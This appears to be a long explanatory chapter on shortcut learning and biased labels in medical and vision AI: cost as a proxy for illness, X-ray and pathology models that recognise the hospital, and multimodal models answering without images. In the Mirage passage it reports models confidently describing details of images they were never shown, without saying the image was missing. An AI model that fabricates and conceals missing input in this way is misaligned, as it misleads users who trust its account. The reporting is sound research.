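There were good reasons to choose cost. Sicker people generally receive more care, so cost and illness are highly correlated. Insurers already record the cost of every claim in the same unit, and the amount of a bill is hard to dispute, while health has no single agreed measure. The programme also existed partly to save money, so expensive patients seemed to have the most to gain. The rest of the industry made the same choice, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

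Some users need to predict cost itself. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) gives the example of insurers, who can properly use predicted spending to set prices and reserves, although the same prediction may be a poor way to decide who needs more care.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average (1.90, compared with 1.20 for White patients), but their average spending was only 12% higher ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540). Their scores were also only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile on average, compared with the 50th for White patients.

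Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

To estimate how this gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no tool can know in advance, so a better label alone might not achieve the full increase.

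The gap arose because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. Less was spent on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Even insured patients can miss care because they lack transport, time off work or child care. Patients' trust in doctors and how doctors treat them also matter. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

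Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each chronic illness leads to $5,000 of care a year for patients with good access and $4,000 for patients with poor access. A patient with four illnesses and good access costs $20,000 a year, and so does a patient with five illnesses and poor access. A tool that predicts cost perfectly gives both the same score. If the programme's cut-off is $20,000, patients with good access qualify with four illnesses, while patients with poor access need five.

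The real software behaved much like this perfect predictor. Among patients with the median score, costs in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was well *calibrated* for cost, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same average cost in both groups, but it was badly calibrated for health. Anyone who tested it only against cost would have found almost no racial bias.

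### Why more records would not help

A classifier can learn to rely less on grass from its errors on cows standing on sand. The hospital software had no such errors to learn from, because when it gave a low score to a very sick patient who then cost little, it had predicted the cost correctly.

Large datasets can compensate for random errors in labels, such as bills that are too high or too low by chance, because these errors average out over millions of patients. But the shortfall in spending on Black patients is consistent, so averaging doesn't remove it. Adding more varied patients would not help if their records were still labelled with cost, and a larger model or longer training would at best make the predictions of cost more accurate.

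More information about each patient can make the ranking worse. In the invented example, suppose the tool's only input is the number of illnesses a patient has, and that half the patients with any given number have poor access. Its best prediction is $4,500 per illness, or $18,000 for four and $22,500 for five. These predictions are wrong for every individual, but they rank the sicker patient first. If the tool is also given an input that reveals access, such as last year's bills, its cost predictions become exact, but the patient with five illnesses now gets the same prediction as the patient with four. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased.

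The manufacturer repeated the bias analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, about 75 times as many people as in the hospital study, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This was a larger test of the software, not a test of training on more data, but it shows that the result was not peculiar to one hospital.

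### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race as an input. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in the top 3%, using records held back from training.

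| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last, so the choice of label mattered more than a developer comparing the predictors on accuracy might have thought.

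The researchers and the manufacturer also tested a fix on the national dataset. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess of chronic conditions fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it did not measure whether patients became healthier. In 2019 the team was still developing a version that the manufacturer could release.

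Doctors' judgement had not corrected for the bias in the scores. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### What the other labels miss

A count of chronic conditions is closer to need than cost is, but it shares some of the same weakness. It includes only diagnosed conditions, and someone who seldom sees a doctor can be ill without a diagnosis. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis, from poor care and barriers to access, among the common sources of bias in medical labels. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) points out that clinicians' judgement also affects which diagnoses they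 record. A tool trained on diagnoses may therefore still underrate the needs of patients with poor access to care, and the measured gap of one chronic illness may understate the real gap. Laboratory results depend less on judgement, but they exist only for patients who have been tested.

Avoidable cost, which covers emergency and hospital care, is closer than total cost to what a care-management programme can change. These programmes mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. But avoidable cost is still a measure of spending, and it misses sick people who never reach a hospital.

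Even with a perfect measure of illness, choosing the sickest patients would still rest on the assumption that they benefit most, and some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. But a measure can be imperfect and still improve on total cost, as both alternatives did by selecting patients with more chronic illness from the same records.

### Label choice in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has looked for ways to catch a bad label before anyone builds a tool on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same three candidate labels. The method identified the least biased label using only 3% of the available data, a sample of 1,024 patient records with equal numbers of Black and White patients. Comparing labels can therefore take far less data than training a tool, provided that the records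 contain a better label.

Standard checks may not prompt anyone to make the comparison. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), cost would have passed a conventional validity evaluation as a reliable measure of how much care people use. The 2019 analysis of patients' health records that exposed the problem was in effect a conflict test.

Language models now write some of the code for such tools. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors, including one for a care-management programme based on a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. They looked for an error separate from the use of cost as a proxy. Enrolment can change a patient's later costs, so enrolled patients' recorded costs may differ from what they would have been without the programme. One remedy is to train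 only on patients who were not enrolled, which assumes that they resemble enrolled patients with the same recorded characteristics.

Without a hint, none of the 180 healthcare responses from the six older models dealt with this problem, and only 3 of 150 from the five newer models did. Another 60 responses from the newer models mentioned the problem but included code that did not address it. Given a plain description of how enrolment affects outcomes and how the hospital would use the predictions, the newer models succeeded 99% of the time and the older models 57%. Zhang and Coston accepted cost as the outcome to predict and left the problem of proxy outcomes to later work, so their results do not show whether a model would object to cost as a measure of need. The choice of outcome may matter a great deal if people defer to the model. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92%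 of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

US rules focus more on a tool's inputs than on its label. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination. This duty does not cover inputs that measure such traits only indirectly (DLA Piper, 2024). The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* argues that the duty should cover every tool, because bias can arise even when no input measures a protected trait. The care-management software would probably fall under the duty because it used age and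 sex, but a version without them could fall outside it and still underestimate the needs of sick Black patients. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but HHS, the US health department, describes those parts as concerning the definition of sex discrimination.

In July 2026 HHS narrowed another legal route by ending liability for *disparate impact*, meaning unequal effects without discriminatory intent, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Choosing a cost label for convenience is a clear example of how such effects arise. The department can still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI.

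Federal health technology officials have also proposed dropping the requirement for "model cards", which describe the predictive tools in certified health software. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. In a February 2026 letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General compared the cards to nutrition labels. A hospital buying a tool to find its sickest patients needs to know, at a minimum, whether the tool predicts illness or spending.

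## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The labels on chest X-rays name the disease itself, unlike the cost labels in the care-management software, and usually come from radiologists' reports. A network trained on these X-rays can still rely on the wrong feature, such as which hospital took the image.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks that detect pneumonia at one hospital also work at another. The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners,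 which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

The researchers scored the networks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

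| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals looked far better than the others when the test set combined the two hospitals. Within each hospital, though, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. Its advantage came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

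A rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. It scored this high because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. If we draw one image of each kind at random, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. There is a 25% chance that both come from the same hospital, in which case the rule can only guess and is right half the time. Adding half of 25% to 73% gives about 0.86.

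To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital, which turned out to be easy. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Data from a single hospital can therefore contain the same kind of proxy.

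### Changing the disease rates

A network can identify the hospital without using that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether the hospital affected the diagnosis, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital changed.

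| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia in the training set, the networks did better on new images from the training hospitals and tended to do worse on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the last one runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the gap in AUC between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for all four unequal sets and close to zero for the balanced one. All the sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

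Pooling images from different hospitals creates this proxy. In a dataset from NIH alone, every image carries the NIH signature, so the signature can't help predict pneumonia. It becomes predictive when Mount Sinai's images are added, because the pneumonia rate is 1.2% in the NIH images and 34.2% in Mount Sinai's, where the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times higher. A network that minimises its errors on the pooled data can be expected to use the signature. It then underestimates pneumonia at NIH, and the signature may not help it predict pneumonia at a third hospital.

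Pooling may still have helped. The jointly trained network had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815, although the confidence intervals overlap. It may have learned both more about pneumonia and a shortcut from the additional images, and its score of 0.931 reflects both.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Its 408 positive images came from a public collection that volunteers had gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative images came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly, no matter how many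 images each source supplied.

The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, which they had expected to be safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on their own test set and poorly on the other dataset. Performance dropped just as much between datasets for smaller, simpler models.

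To find the cues, the researchers first made *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left–right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, consistent with the presence or absence of disease, but also different markers and borders.

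Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the odds. These edits are the most direct evidence that the predictions relied on the markers and shoulder position, because the rest of the picture stayed the same. However, the published figures for the markers come from one pair of images.

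Testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that uses it will pass the test at the new hospital. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

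More careful collection removes some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Other cues, such as markers, would need separate tests.

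### When a second hospital makes things worse

The COVID-19 datasets were unusually confounded. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the more ordinary decision to add data from a second hospital. They used four public chest X-ray collections with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels, such as pneumonia, enlarged heart and "any disease". For each label and each pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on the first hospital's data with one trained on data from both. They tested both networks at both hospitals and recorded worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital).

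Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), which is surprising because half of the test groups came from that hospital. When the researchers held the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%, so the extra images had offset some of the harm.

A network could again recognise the hospital, naming the right one out of four 73% of the time from an 8-by-8-pixel square at the centre of the X-ray. Features from every disease network also separated the hospitals almost perfectly, even hospitals the network had never seen. Some of these networks had trained on X-rays from a single hospital, so recognising the site could not have helped them predict anything during training. Finding site information in a network's features therefore does not prove that its diagnoses depend on the site.

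Compton and colleagues examined the pattern of errors to test whether networks relied on the hospital. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, a network that uses the hospital as a clue should become more accurate on sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and less accurate on the other two groups. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data hurt performance.

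Adding data from another hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital relatively more useful as a clue. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. All of these networks were weak on their worst group, with a median accuracy of only 16% for pneumonia, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how a system ready for use would perform.

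For balanced sampling, the researchers discarded images without the disease from one hospital until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This improved on simple pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had been harmful, and in 33 of those it also beat training at one hospital. But in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse, probably because it discarded data. Balancing is most useful when disease rates differ greatly between hospitals and is a poor default otherwise.

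### Pathology models that encode the medical centre

The networks in these X-ray studies were small by current standards. Zech and colleagues' network had about 7 million parameters and had learned its general features from ordinary photographs. Many developers now start from *foundation models*, which are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and developers train a small classifier on the embeddings for each medical task.

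Pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, has many such models. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, so slides carry traces of the medical centre they came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, a 2025 study, measured how much of this information remained in the embeddings of ten pretrained models. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the medical centre could be identified with 93% to 99% accuracy from the embeddings of all but one model. The models' classification errors could also be traced to misleading images from the same centre.

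Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, distinguished between embeddings that encode the centre an image came from and embeddings dominated by it. They tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 small image tiles showing either tumour or normal tissue. For each tile, they measured the average embedding distance *s* to neighbours with the same tissue type from another centre, and the average distance *o* to neighbours with the other tissue type from the same centre. The tile's margin is (*o* − *s*)/(*o* + *s*). A positive margin means that tissue type shapes the embedding more than the centre does, and a negative margin means the opposite.

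The table gives four of the pathology models and DINOv2-B, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs that served as a comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on tissue type | Accuracy on medical centre | Median margin | Tiles with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.19 | 17.4% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
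| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

All 20 pathology models encoded the centre, with accuracies between 91% and 100%, but only seven had a negative median margin. CONCHv1.5 and Hibou-L recognised tumours equally well, so a developer who compared only their tumour accuracy would not have seen that the centre dominated one of them. Pretraining on pathology images did not guarantee robustness either, since eleven of the pathology models had a lower median margin than the model pretrained on photographs.

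Grisi and colleagues also checked whether the margin predicts reliance. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings while strengthening the link between centre and tissue type in the training data. Classifiers built on models with higher margins lost less accuracy. Across three datasets, the rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 in tests on familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. A foundation model can therefore encode the centre without harm until someone trains a classifier on data in which the centre predicts the diagnosis. Similarly, much of the Waterbirds networks' reliance on the background came from the last layer.

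The same problem appears in models that summarise a whole slide. Grisi and colleagues tested four of these models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and the centre could be identified almost perfectly from each model's summaries. In the planted-link test at those centres, the classifiers lost 6.5% to 24.5% of their above-chance performance, depending on the model.

These signatures can change a diagnosis, at least in experiments. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. Tests on stored slides can't show how often this happens to patients.

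### What reduced the signature

Pretraining on more data seems to make models more robust to differences between centres. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, compared 20 pathology models on a robustness index, which runs from 0 when the centre dominates to 1 when tissue does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that robustness had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. The models also differed in design and in the variety of their data, so the amount of data may not fully explain the differences in robustness. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) suggests that variety matters more than volume, although it measured general performance instead of robustness to the centre.

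Model size is a less reliable guide to robustness. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which performed better than larger models when the stain or scanner changed.

Developers can also try to remove the signature directly. Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours and corrected the embeddings for differences between centres, but accuracy still dropped across centres. A newer approach uses matched images of the same tissue under different stains or scanners, so that the image's appearance is no longer tied to the tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on these images improved existing foundation models. This approach adds a particular kind of data variety after pretraining, and it requires rescanning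 or restaining the tissue.

### Answering without the image

A model that recognises the hospital has to process the image to do so. General multimodal models also accept text, so they can use the wording of a question as a proxy for what the image shows.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and their answers seldom mentioned that the image was missing. The researchers also tested models on a separate set of 200 questions without images. On average, these models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

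The retained share exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions would keep 62.5% of its score by guessing at random. The results on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five answer options, are easier to interpret. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 49.2% without images and 65.9% with them. The newer Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% and 77.8%, so the images contributed much more to its result.

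Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the more than 570,000 public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The large training set had taught the model the habits of the benchmark's question writers, but not how to read X-rays.

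To get a fairer test, the researchers deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. The filter unavoidably removed many questions that do require the image, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about half of the questions.

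A model that can answer without an image might still use the image when it has one. To test this, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then kept each question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was sometimes the same and sometimes the opposite. A system that read the images perfectly would change its answer only when the correct answer changed.

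Three multimodal models and one image-only classifier used the image, but imperfectly. They changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer reversed, and 18% to 26% when it stayed the same. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Mistral-Small-4, with 119 billion parameters, changed its answers about equally often in both cases, while a medical model with only 4 billion parameters was among those that used the image. Size evidently didn't determine whether a model used the image, though these systems also differ in many other ways.

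Overall accuracy hid these differences. A text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal systems. In one group of 452 questions the finding was always present, so the text-only model scored 91.8% by mostly answering yes. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions whose answers depended on the X-ray, and averaged accuracy over the yes and no cases so that a constant answer would score 50%. On these questions, the best multimodal model scored 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the text-only model. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

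*MedQA-MM* (2026) shows the effect of model size more clearly because it tested several sizes from one family, Qwen3.5. The table compares accuracy with and without the image. In both cases, the model had the question and the answer options.

| Parameters (billions) | Without the image | With the image | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.3% | 40.5% | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 47.6% | 53.4% | 5.8 points |
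| 27 | 56.6% | 68.0% | 11.4 points |
| 122 (10 active at a time) | 54.6% | 65.2% | 10.6 points |

Larger models generally got more from both the images and the text. A separate 9-billion-parameter model that received only the questions and options scored 53.75%, not far below the 58.3% scored by a Qwen3.5 model of the same size that also received the images. The rising total scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the images.

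Careful question writing can largely prevent models from answering from the text alone. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, models that weren't shown the images scored close to chance. Medical training doesn't guarantee better use of images. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations from China, the few specialised medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points from patients' pictures, substantially less than leading general-purpose models did.

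## Image recognisers from one million to billions of pictures

ImageNet, on which many of the bird and X-ray networks first trained, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers have since moved to web collections of up to 12.8 billion pictures, roughly ten thousand times as many. Researchers have run several of the same conflict tests on networks trained on ImageNet and networks trained on web collections.

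### Elephant skin on a cat

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the common view that ImageNet networks recognised objects by shape, as people do. The test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The team made 1,280 of these with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had correctly classified the original cat picture.

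People viewed each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. This percentage is a network's *shape preference*.

Texture is a less arbitrary proxy than grass or a hospital's metal token, since an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. But networks that depended on texture were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and line drawings, which show an object's shape without its texture.

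Training on ImageNet did little to encourage networks to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, too small to contain an object's outline. Its top five answers included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On these pictures, the patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape preference of 81%.

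The repainted collection had the same number of pictures as the original, and the network had the same architecture, so only the variety of the data had changed. As in the cow and camel example, the repair had a drawback, lowering top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 92.9% to 82.6%. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one removed this loss.

### Shape preference in larger models

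In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the test on 52 models, including one trained on 940 million pictures. Several types of model classified pictures by shape more often than the older networks did, though none matched people. Very large transformers then closed most of the gap. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) describes their use of shape as comparable to people's, citing work on a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. The model card in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that this model relies less on spurious correlations, but notes that the evidence comes from limited studies and particular benchmarks. The model also differed from the 2018 networks in architecture and training data, so its size may not explain the whole improvement.

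These influences are easier to separate in CLIP-type models because developers have trained so many of them. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of one network for pictures and one for text. Training adjusts both networks until they produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for a picture and another picture's caption. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the caption that best matches the picture. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. OpenAI trained the original models on 400 million captioned pictures, and other groups have trained theirs on public web collections such as LAION.

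*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape preference of about 60% for one of OpenAI's CLIP transformers. OpenAI's CLIP version of ResNet-50 was trained on about 300 times as many pictures as the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 of 2018, but it scored only 21%, almost the same as the older model. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* found gains of 7% and 12% from CLIP training in two newer architectures. More pictures and captions evidently raise shape preference in some architectures but hardly at all in others.

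Model size has no consistent effect within the CLIP family. In the same 2024 comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters had a shape preference of 56.6%, below the 66.4% of a smaller model in the family. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared two CLIP models trained on the same data and found a shape preference of 54% for the larger and 63% for the smaller. However, the smaller model also divided pictures into larger patches, 32 pixels wide rather than 14. According to *FlexiViT* (2022), larger patches raise shape preference mainly because they make networks worse at recognising texture. Suppose a network matches the shape in 30 pictures out of 100 and the texture in 70. If its texture matches fall to 30, its shape preference rises from 30% to 50%, although it recognises no more shapes.

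Fine-tuning can also remove a pretrained model's preference for shape. Fine-tuning one CLIP model on ImageNet cut its shape preference from 59.8% to 32.1%. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* found the same tendency when the fine-tuning used ordinary category labels, but fine-tuning that kept CLIP's caption-matching objective preserved the preference.

A preference for shape also does not guarantee reliable recognition. Some of the 52 models in the 2021 study had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. Their shape preferences were among the strongest, yet their accuracy dropped by 50% when pictures were turned by 90 degrees.

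### Why CLIP did well on unfamiliar pictures

OpenAI's CLIP models became known for doing well on pictures unlike those in ImageNet, such as sketches, artworks and household objects photographed from odd angles. On a second ImageNet test set, which researchers collected by repeating the original procedure, most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lost about 6.

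Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on unfamiliar pictures too, so they needed a measure that accounts for this. *Effective robustness* is how much more accurate a model is on the unfamiliar pictures than ImageNet-trained networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. If those networks typically get 75% on ImageNet and 63% on the new test, a model that gets 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new test has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

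They considered five explanations. To test whether the captions helped during training, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the captions and another on the category labels, using the same pictures. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The team then took 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training was known to give some robustness, and trained a network on the pictures alone. They fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for category names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection, and its effective robustness was similar.

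The source of the pictures was the only remaining explanation for the advantage. The wording of the test captions did not account for it, and neither did contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Earlier studies had already ruled out data size, because training on random subsets of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

The 2021 study of 52 models seemed to find the opposite, since training on larger datasets had the biggest effect of anything it examined. But it measured raw accuracy on sketches and distorted pictures, which tends to rise with overall accuracy. Its larger datasets also came from different sources, so they could have been more varied as well as larger.

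*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether models trained on web collections do well because those collections contain near-copies of the test pictures. It removed the training pictures that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's pictures did. Models trained on the remainder kept most of their performance and were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of equal accuracy.

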